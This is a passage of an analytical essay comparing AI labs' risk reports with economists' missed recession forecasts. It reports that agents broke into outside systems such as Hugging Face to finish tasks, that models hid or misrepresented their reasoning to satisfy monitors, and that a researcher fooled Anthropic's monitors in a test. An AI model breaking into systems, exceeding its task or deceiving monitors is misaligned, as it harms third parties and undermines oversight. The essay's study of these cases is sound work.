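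The public wording, "less than a factor of 2", was true but covered a wide range. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, as in the policy's example, a factor of 1.3 would bring a 17-fold gain and a factor of 1.97 would bring a 76-fold gain (9 to the power 1.97).

It also left out the probability that the true factor was above 2, which readers needed. If Anthropic's estimate was 1.97 with a standard error of 0.3 (an invented figure), that probability would be about 46%. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, but even if we lower it to 1.8, the probability is still 25%. This is much like an economist publishing "2% growth" without mentioning a one-in-four chance of recession.

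The August verdict may nevertheless have been correct. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold, but according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. The public report's main fault was that it hid how close the call was.

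#### How fast was progress by October?

On the same day, METR published a broader assessment of Anthropic, based on about eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. Most of its team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

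Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 it had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR also estimated, subjectively, that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase in speed by October.

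The public can't examine the rest of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers go faster.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a factor of 2 is a bigger change than it sounds. If progress in algorithms grows with the square root of both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments, then doubling that progress with the same computing power takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. In informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, Anthropic's staff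 said that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

There is a good argument that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. The policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, which may be faster than the average METR used. If the fastest sustained pace was 20% above that average, for example, a pace 1.9 times the average would be only about 1.6 times the fastest. Anthropic had also gone through a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

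#### From "not met" to "met"

Anthropic changed its position across three versions of a passage in its securities filings, which Zinner compared. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

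That was 88 days after the August report. One day earlier, Anthropic had written in a system card that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two verdicts are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. But someone who read only the system card would have gotten the wrong impression. Zinner found no separate announcement of the change, and the filing doesn't specify the models Anthropic has in mind, the acceleration it expects from them or the date.

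I think Anthropic's August decision not to declare the threshold met was defensible on the policy's "observe" condition but weak on its "expect" condition. The policy already included the word "expect", Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and its models were still improving, so it's hard to see why it wouldn't have expected to pass 2 before long. However, the policy also requires that automation plausibly cause much of the acceleration, and in August Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors had caused the 2025 speed-up, though it believed AI was a key reason the faster pace had continued.

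The delay mattered because the threshold is supposed to be an early warning. Anthropic had planned to complete several safeguards by the time its models reached the threshold. One was to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour. In August, the blogger Mowshowitz judged in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company was "not that close" to completing them all. Outsiders would have learned from a published estimate of "about 2, and possibly above it" that time was short.

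Outsiders also underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Neither had seen the private data at the time. An estimate of the speed-up using only released models was about 1.7 times, compared with 1.9 once METR included internal ones. So the lack of private data explains much of the outsiders' error, but it can't explain the difference between Anthropic's public and private reports.

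### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mowshowitz describes most of the harm as incidental to what the agents were trying to do.

METR, an outside evaluator, came closest to making a prediction. In its June 2026 progress report, it expected agents acting without permission inside AI labs to become more plausible within months (METR, 2026). The direction was right, but "more plausible" is too vague to score. METR also described a test in which one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that also covered the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately, so METR thought it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

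Anthropic's 2025 list of routes to a catastrophe has no entry for a model that breaks into an outside company's systems just to finish a task. The closest entries are "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation", in which a model escapes its developer's control, and sabotage inside other AI developers. Anthropic may have omitted such break-ins because most wouldn't lead to a catastrophe.

In August OpenAI paused parts of Astra, its next large model. A pause delays a lab's work and costs it money, so it is better evidence of the lab's concern than a word like "low" in a risk statement. But readers can't tell from the pause how likely OpenAI thought serious harm was.

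#### Anthropic's own incidents

The events at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

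Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search missed a fourth incident, which it found in August while assembling records to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incident of similar severity.

The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Anthropic's February report covered. Nobody found the incident until August, so Anthropic didn't know about it when it published its "very low" verdict on misalignment. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a separate Anthropic report on sabotage by the same model and found the evidence generally clear, also without knowing about the incident.

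Ordinary testing could easily miss behaviour this rare. The first search found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts where Claude might have had internet access, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have a 98% chance of producing no incidents. The true rate probably varies a lot between tasks, and all four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Still, the incidents were hard to find, and Anthropic found them only once it had a reason to look.

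In April, though, Anthropic had reported seeing models take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks and, in rare cases, hide what they were doing. It did not think this implied a significantly elevated risk of significantly harmful actions. After the incidents, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two flaws in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's earlier system cards had described both. So Anthropic knew about these tendencies but had not forecast the incidents, much as an economist can describe a credit boom without forecasting the recession that follows.

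#### Why the misalignment verdict rose

Anthropic cited the cybersecurity incidents when it raised its misalignment rating in August. These break-ins were evidence about the factors behind its earlier assessment, including how often models misbehave and how quickly Anthropic notices. They didn't prove that assessment wrong, because it was about catastrophes and the break-ins weren't catastrophic.

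Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had chosen "low" because it was less certain than before. Mowshowitz found this hard to follow because Anthropic had separately rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as someone tampering with a model's training, as "low". The overall risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so it could hardly be "very low". The objection is sound if "low" means the same thing in both ratings, but readers can't check this because the scale has no numbers.

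Mowshowitz would have been inclined to say "medium", partly because Anthropic didn't notice the incidents when they happened. METR's review of the verdict doesn't settle the disagreement, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they assessed its argument rather than the underlying data.

### Eleven months with a gap in the safeguards

Anthropic also retroactively changed its February rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon from "very low" to "low". It did so because of a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that are supposed to block dangerous requests. Its August report discloses that the gap had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls the new rating a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

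A gap like this can matter even if it affects only a small share of requests. Suppose a filter normally blocks 95% of dangerous requests, and a fault leaves a tenth of all requests unfiltered (again, invented numbers). The share of dangerous requests that get through rises from 5% to 14.5%, so the expected harm nearly triples even though the model hasn't changed.

Unlike the misalignment verdict, the February rating was too low when Anthropic published it, as the company later acknowledged. Anthropic had assumed that a safeguard worked as intended and hadn't checked it thoroughly enough to find the gap in it. Nobody seems to have hidden a worse estimate. The company deserves credit for correcting the rating publicly, which economists rarely do with an old growth forecast, but readers had the mistaken rating for about six months.

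The risk rating for automated research also seems to have risen. METR's May review quotes the February rating as "very low", and its November review agrees with Anthropic that the risk was "low". The same commentary describes the rating as unchanged at "low". The accounts may differ because Anthropic revised the February report after METR's review.

### Bad news about capability and bad news about harm

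The labs in the table reported bad news about capability or progress three times. OpenAI twice treated a model as "High" capability, and Anthropic said it expected the pace of progress to double. None of the labs forecast harm, in the sense of saying beforehand that serious harm was likely or rating its risk above "low". Anthropic's warning to investors about what its technology "could" do is too vague to count as a forecast.

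METR's record is similar. In November it reported bad news about capability three times. It said that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by July and that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled by October. The post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were quickly getting better at skills useful for AI research and were becoming harder to measure. METR's one adverse forecast was its June warning about agents acting without permission. It agreed with Anthropic's "low" or "very low" ratings in October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026.

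METR doesn't sell AI models, so a lab's wish to protect its business can't be the only reason such forecasts are missing. Capability is also easier to report on than future harm, because evaluators can test a model today, while harm depends on what people and models do later. The evaluators may also think a catastrophe is unlikely.

Anthropic raised its ratings of harm four times in 2026, counting the small step in April and the apparent change on automated research. Those two changes did not follow any known failure. The other two, on misalignment and on chemical and biological weapons, came only after Anthropic discovered that something had gone wrong, and in both cases the problem began before it published the lower rating.

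## Do AI labs understate or overstate the risk?

The three explanations for missed recessions imply different things about AI labs. If catastrophes are simply hard to foresee, a lab's findings of low risk will mostly be right, and the occasional surprise will catch outside reviewers too. If career concerns are the main cause, labs' risk assessments will cluster and shift together after an incident. If pressure from the people who pay is the main cause, labs will sound milder in public than in private, and they will put bad news where it does them little harm or helps sell the product.

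The first prediction has held up so far. No catastrophe has followed a verdict of low risk, and METR had also missed the unauthorised access that Anthropic discovered in August, seven months late. But this is weak support, because verdicts of low risk would probably look right by now even if the true risk were many times higher.

Anthropic raised its risk ratings several times in 2026 and doesn't seem to have lowered any. An honest forecaster's revisions should average out to zero, but this pattern could still be consistent with honest forecasting, because the models became more capable over the year and estimates of rare risks tend to move unevenly anyway. Suppose a lab puts a risk at 1%, and a review has a one-in-ten chance of finding a problem that raises it to 5.5%. If the review finds nothing, the estimate should fall to 0.5%. The average is still 1%, but nine reviews in ten lead to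 a small cut, which probably wouldn't show on a scale of "very low" and "low", while one in ten leads to a larger rise, which might.

Clustering is harder to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations after their models broke into real systems last summer, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower AI development, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX soon responded favourably. Labs that were herding would behave like this, but so would honest ones, because a break-in by one lab's model is evidence about similar models elsewhere.

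Testing the payer view requires knowing what a lab's different payers want. Customers want a product that is powerful and safe. Investors want growth, but they can sue over risks that the company hid. Anyone who picks the payer after reading a statement can make the view fit it, so the cleanest test compares what a lab told two audiences about the same thing. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2, but in the private version it called a higher figure plausible. This fits the payer view, although Anthropic may also have wanted to keep details from competitors.

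### The case for understatement

Anthropic was worth $965 billion when it filed confidentially to go public, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). At that value, a 1% fall in the share price costs shareholders nearly $10 billion. Labs also pay many of their staff partly in shares, so the people who write and check a risk statement can lose money if it alarms investors.

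Competition also gives labs a reason to understate the risk. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company tells investors it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. A risk finding that forced it to stop this work would threaten the whole business.

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the labs' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading account of it to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several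 employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

No lab has published an assessment this bleak. But two dozen people are a tiny share of the staff at two large companies, and some of the sources worked at neither. "Many" could mean 5% of employees or 60%. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter.

The employees may also be describing different models from those the official verdicts cover. Anthropic's "low" rating in August covered models up to 15 July, while Mills reported in late November on models that the labs hadn't released. A lab could agree that a model is too dangerous to release, keep it in-house and truthfully report little risk from its products. But Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

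Anthropic's next risk report is due by mid-February 2027. If it covers the models that frightened these employees and still rates the risk "low" without explaining why the employees were wrong, the case that labs understate the risk will be much stronger.

### The case for overstatement

Some critics think labs exaggerate the danger, because a model that sounds too dangerous to release also sounds worth buying. Bloomberg reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". In June, days after its confidential filing, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the deal. A company that makes this offer doesn't have to do anything until everyone else accepts. Karpf makes a similar point about Amodei's September appeal, which came while Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares.

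Alarm may also lead to rules that favour large companies. When Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation in November, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). If a new law cost every developer $100 million a year (an invented figure), Anthropic would lose about 0.15% of its annual revenue, based on its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. A start-up with sales of $50 million would have to close.

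But a company can benefit from a rule that is also justified, so we can't judge from the motive whether the warnings are true. The staff evidence also counts against the marketing theory. If executives were inflating the danger to impress customers, employees who knew the models would probably be calmer in private than their companies are in public, but the ones who spoke to Mills were more alarmed.

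Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to Fortune. He also said he was leaving the industry, so he would have little to gain from promoting either company.

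The labs' formal verdicts also fit poorly with the claim that they overstate risk. A lab that wanted to use fear to advertise its power could have rated its current models "high" risk, and none has. Calling the technology terrifying in the long run and this year's product safe would make more commercial sense. Anthropic's statements follow that pattern, but an honest lab that expected the danger to grow would write the same thing.

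### The case for broad reliability

Anthropic has voluntarily disclosed damaging facts. In its August report, it said it had run unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and that its grading during training had put pressure on models' written reasoning, which could teach them to hide their thinking. Mowshowitz had doubted that such reports would be useful and said he had been wrong. He was somewhat reassured, as long as Anthropic wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it".

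Outside reviewers have also mostly agreed with the verdicts, even when they thought the published evidence was too thin, as METR did in its May review. But their agreement isn't fully independent, because they rely heavily on what the lab shows them, and a false statement from the lab could mislead them too.

Amodei has offered another argument, which is that Anthropic pays for its caution. In October Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI criticised the company on X, and Amodei replied with nine decisions from the past year that he said had cost it commercially. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises the list:

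- helping to pass SB 53, a California AI safety law
- strict filters on biological questions
- delaying the Mythos models
- an essay calling for AI policy
- a dispute with the US Department of War
- support for export controls
- refusing to sell to companies controlled from China
- publishing long risk reports and system cards
- giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

Some of these clearly put Anthropic at a disadvantage. It had its first Mythos models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. The dispute with the Department of War began after Anthropic refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President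 Trump then said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

Most items on the list are little help in judging whether Anthropic's forecasts are accurate, because a company can give away stock and still be too optimistic about its models. The Mythos delay is more relevant because it shows that a worrying internal assessment can stop a sale, which gives outsiders some reason to take the company's reassuring assessments seriously. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were real but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

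Calvin gave nine examples of his own, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and a rewritten safety policy that dropped Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei called four of them ordinary business, defended two as necessary for flexibility, and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the other three better.

One of those three is direct evidence about the company's candour. Anthropic wrote to Congress that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back. The letter wasn't flatly false, because a model that does harm to finish its assigned task may have no other goal. But it left out the less reassuring part of the explanation, which was that the company's own analysis also blamed flaws in the models.

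### What one company tells different audiences

Amodei has said that the chance of AI destroying humanity is between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. He sounded calmer on television in September, when Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. So8res (2026) recounts in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that the closest he came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". He has been more dramatic in his essays, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may lack the maturity to wield it.

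| Audience | What Anthropic or Amodei told them |
|---|---|
| Readers of the August risk report | The risk from current models is "low" |
| Congress | The break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration |
| Television viewers | The chance of things going wrong is "not all that high" |
| Investors | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Readers of Amodei's essays | Humanity is entering a "turbulent and inevitable" rite of passage |

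Stock analysts who recommended a share while forecasting weak earnings for it gave two messages about the same company at once. Most of the statements in the table instead cover different subjects or periods. The August report covers Anthropic's present models, while the essay covers all of AI over many years, so both could be sincere.

In three cases, though, Anthropic or Amodei gave the public or Congress a milder account than they gave another audience. The public August report was milder than the private one, and the letter to Congress was milder than the company's own analysis of the break-ins. Amodei's television answer was milder than his own estimate, unless he doesn't consider a one-in-ten chance of human extinction very high.

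Three cases are a small sample, and critics drew attention to some of them because they looked bad. The cases still suggest that Anthropic tends to understate risk, though apparently only modestly, when it describes its own models to potential customers and regulators. Nobody has found that it privately rated a risk "high" while publicly calling it "low". There is less comparable evidence about OpenAI and Google DeepMind because neither has shown outsiders as much of its private reasoning.

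### Reading the securities filing

Anthropic's IPO filing looks like an exception, because it gave investors the most alarming formal statement any lab has made. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the filing's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

The length of a company's risk disclosure is a poor measure of the danger. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and poses no obvious threat of human extinction, used 50,400 words. A company that leaves out a risk can face a lawsuit if the harm happens, while adding a paragraph has almost no downside. Growth forecasters have the opposite incentive, because a false alarm hurts them more than a miss they share with other forecasters. Anthropic would also have had difficulty leaving out extinction, because its executives had already discussed it in public.

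Before the filing appeared, the website The State of AI pointed out that talking about existential risk had done Anthropic unusually little harm and had helped set its brand apart. A prospectus is different because the company's officers and directors sign it and can be liable for its contents. That liability makes them less likely to invent facts but does little to discourage vague warnings about what AI "could" do.

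Journalists called these risk factors the most extreme in history. Mowshowitz thought the same document played down the danger "quite a lot", because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats misalignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. Both descriptions are fair. No earlier company had warned investors about extinction, but if this company's leaders believe the chance is 10% or more, a brief mention with no number seriously understates the risk.

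The specific warnings are more useful. According to Nolan, the filing acknowledges worry about catastrophe "within our organization". It also says that models have become better at concealing their objectives or behaviour, so Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline". This matters for the August verdict, which relied partly on tests for misalignment. The August report had listed a related limitation, that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The filing is consistent with that report, but it suggests that future "low" verdicts will have less evidence behind them unless Anthropic finds better tests.

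### Low risk now, catastrophe later

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly to Coxon's resignation. He wrote that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Less than a month earlier, Anthropic had rated the risk from its current models "low".

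These two statements can both be honest, partly because they cover different lengths of time. If a recession has the same 12% chance every year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 72%. An economist could sincerely call a recession unlikely next year and likely within the decade.

The gap between one-year and ten-year risk is much wider if the danger grows. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, which few people would call low for human extinction. But if the risk doubles every year as models improve, a 10% risk over the decade means about 0.01% in the first year and about 5% in the tenth. A lab could then correctly call the first year's risk low while expecting disaster to become a serious possibility by the end of the decade.

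However, this works better for probability than for expected harm, which is what the August report rates. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people still has an expected toll of 800,000 deaths.

Labs can also separate their own contribution to the risk from the total. Suppose three labs are racing, the overall chance of catastrophe is 10%, and it would stay at 10% if any one dropped out, because the other two would carry on. Each lab could then say it adds no risk, although all three could remove the danger by stopping together. Coxon described something close to this when he said researchers see the hazards and continue because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

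A lab that rates the risk from today's models as low and also has a frightening view of the next decade isn't necessarily hiding anything. But readers can't use a rating of today's models to plan ahead. The August report doesn't rate the risk from future models, and Mowshowitz would have liked it to project that risk.

### What lab leaders got right

Lab leaders do have a forecasting record on capability. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, were among the furthest off, along with the public. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. AI experts did better but still underestimated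 progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Todd expected faster progress than most, but his forecast was still far too low. He predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

People who dismissed the leaders' capability forecasts as hype were more wrong than the leaders were, so anyone who thinks that danger rises with capability should take the leaders' long-run warnings more seriously. But the leaders had advantages that don't carry over to forecasts of harm. They could see unreleased models, and they were forecasting something they were spending billions of dollars to bring about. Optimism about capability also pleases investors, so the payer view would predict the small error they made.

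Nobody can yet score the labs' forecasts of harm in the same way. In September, Amodei came close to making one that could be scored. The Associated Press reported his warning that within six to twelve months, or between March and September 2027, AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. But the forecast is about what AI will be able to do, so a 2027 without such a takeover wouldn't refute it.

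### Where the comparison with economists breaks down

An and colleagues could check forecasters against 153 recessions, but there have been no AI catastrophes to check labs' risk statements against. If a lab claimed that its annual risk was below 1%, confirming this with 95% confidence would take about 300 lab-years without a catastrophe. Even those years wouldn't be comparable, because labs replace their models every few months. Claims that labs understate or overstate the risk therefore have to rest on indirect evidence, such as incentives and conflicting statements.

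Labs can also change the outcome they are forecasting, whereas a bank's economist has almost no influence on next year's growth. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices affect the size of the risk. A lab can add safeguards, delay a release or stop training.

Successful warnings can look like false alarms. Suppose a lab's staff put the risk from a new model at 10%, the lab spends four months on safeguards, and the risk falls to 1%. Both estimates were right, because the 10% was the risk without those safeguards. If nothing bad happens, critics may say the staff exaggerated.

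This control also provides an innocent explanation for low verdicts. Unlike an economist who expects a recession, a lab that finds a high risk can delay the model's release until the risk is lower, and publish its verdict then. If labs always did this, every published verdict on a released model would be low, even if internal reviews had often found serious danger.

The same control makes it hard for a lab to publish a high risk rating. A lab that rated its own models "high" risk and carried on would be admitting that it had chosen to endanger the public, and regulators and courts would want to know why. So a lab that doesn't want to stop has a strong reason to find that the risk is low. Economists have never had such a reason with recessions, because predicting one doesn't require them to stop anything.

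A lab's risk rating also depends on a forecast of its own conduct. A lab that rates the risk as low assumes that its staff will read the alerts, keep the filters working and refuse to cut corners when a rival releases something better. The IMF has a similar problem when it assumes that a borrowing government will keep its promises. At least one such assumption was wrong at Anthropic, where a gap in the filters for chemical and biological weapons went unnoticed for eleven months.

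A lab writes its own warning thresholds and can rewrite them, whereas economists can't decide that a shrinking economy is growing. Anthropic revised two of its thresholds between its February and August reports, and Mowshowitz thinks the new one for novel biological weapons covers fewer routes to harm. He expects a lab to change a threshold, or find some other way to ignore the result, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects labs to act if a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold. If he is right, "threshold not reached" partly reflects the lab's judgement about whether it needs to act, so readers can't treat it as a measurement.

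## Ways of writing a risk statement so that bad outcomes can appear in it

Economists who have to publish a single number usually choose one that doesn't show a recession. Labs similarly tend to choose "low" when they have to describe a risk in one word. A better format would let the writer include a bad outcome without predicting it, and let readers check later whether the writer took it seriously enough. Weather forecasters, central banks, bank regulators and engineers have all tried formats that do at least one of the two.

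### Probabilities with a score

Since 1965 the US National Weather Service has published a chance of rain with its forecasts. A forecaster can therefore mention rain without predicting it, and everyone knows the outcome within a day or so.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of these forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on three of them. The penalty is 0.7² on each wet day and 0.3² on each dry day, which averages 0.21. Forecasting 10% every day would have averaged a penalty of 0.25, and forecasting 0% would have averaged 0.30.

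In the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that National Weather Service forecasters were very well calibrated. When they gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of the time. They had plenty of practice. Someone who makes one forecast a day gets about 1,000 results in three years, while an economist who makes one recession forecast a year will see a recession about once every eight years.

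The forecasters also had little reason to prefer one answer. Commercial broadcasters have a reason to overstate the chance of rain, because viewers mind getting wet more than they mind carrying an umbrella for nothing. In 2008 Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim found that the Weather Channel overstated small chances of rain.

Brier scores work less well for rare events. Suppose the true chance of a serious incident is 1%. A lab that says 10% adds 0.0081 to its expected penalty, while a lab that says 0.1% adds only 0.000081. Both are wrong by a factor of ten, but overstating the risk adds 100 times as much penalty as understating it. The logarithmic score works better here. It depends on the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, so a forecaster who says 0% gets an infinite penalty if the event occurs. In this example, using the logarithmic score reduces the ratio from 100 to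 about five.

A regulator should also reward each lab for its score and not for its rank among the labs. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that rewarding only the winner can give even the best forecaster a reason to be dishonest. Suppose one forecaster knows whether each event has a 10% or a 90% chance, while the rivals know nothing and say 50% every time. With enough events, the expert is more likely to win by saying 30% and 70% instead. This lowers the expert's expected score but makes a very bad score less likely, and the expert is so far ahead that only a very bad score could lose the contest.

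### Ranges and bad tails

The Bank of England started each fan chart with the most likely outcome and based the width of the fan on its own past forecast errors. Its interest-rate committee then adjusted the width, and tilted the fan if it thought the risks lay mostly on one side.

Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended abolishing the Bank of England's fan charts, which in theory make the possibility of a bad year visible. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), he found that the Monetary Policy Committee's adjustments to the charts had "little or no explicit grounding in data or quantitative analysis". The charts also treated inflation, growth and unemployment separately, although a shock to one usually affects the others, and journalists rarely printed them. He suggested that the Bank instead publish its record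 of past errors, a discussion of the main risks, and scenarios. The Bank said it would accept all twelve of his recommendations, according to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*.

A record of past errors is easy to produce and hard to dispute. If the IMF printed beside each spring forecast that its forecasts for recession years had been almost six percentage points too high at that stage, readers would see how far off a forecast of "2% growth" could be if a recession came.

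Other economists estimate the bad tail directly. *Vulnerable Growth* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2019) does this with quantile regression. An ordinary regression estimates average growth for given conditions, while quantile regression can estimate a level that growth will fall below only 5% of the time. This level is often called growth-at-risk. The method weights outcomes below the fitted line 19 times as heavily as outcomes above it, which pushes the line down until only one outcome in 20 lies below it.

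They found that when financial conditions tightened, the worst plausible outcomes for US growth became much worse, while the best barely changed. A central bank could therefore keep its main growth forecast at 2% while lowering the rate it gives growth a 5% chance of falling below from, say, −1% to −4%. It could report that change without predicting a recession. However, there are few recessions to base such estimates on, and in 2020 Plagborg-Møller and colleagues found that financial variables gave little precise warning of extreme outcomes beyond what they implied about average growth.

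A lab could easily publish a range for the pace of AI progress. A 90% range around Anthropic's private August estimate of just below 2 would have run from about 1.5 to 2.5, using the standard error of 0.3 assumed earlier. Readers would have seen that the threshold of 2 was near the middle.

If regulators score such ranges, their choice of scoring rule matters. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) shows that proper scoring rules penalise some errors more than others. For a bell curve, one popular rule, the continuous ranked probability score, penalises a forecast with twice the true spread about twice as much as one with half the true spread, so it favours overconfidence. The logarithmic score penalises the narrow forecast about two and a half times as much as the wide one.

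A risk statement that gives only the loss at the 5% level can miss a catastrophe entirely. For example, a plant with a 1% annual chance of an explosion has a loss of zero at that level. For a hazard like this, a lab has to state the chance that harm exceeds a fixed size, such as 1,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage.

### Scenarios that nobody has to believe

In April 2026, when the war in the Middle East had made energy prices very hard to predict, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three scenarios. Alan Taylor, who sits on the Bank's interest-rate committee, notes in *Central reservations* (2026) that the report contained no central forecast, which had happened only once before in recent memory, at the start of the pandemic. The Bank's February forecast had put April inflation at 2%, but it came in at 2.8%, almost entirely because of energy.

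A scenario describes what would happen under a stated condition, such as what inflation would do if energy prices rose sharply. An institution can use one to publish a very bad outcome without claiming to expect it. The Bank of England has sometimes done this by accident. In November 2022 it projected a long recession, largely because its method assumed the interest rates implied by financial markets. Bernanke thinks those rates were higher than its rate-setting committee expected. Someone counting recession forecasts could easily have recorded the projection as a prediction.

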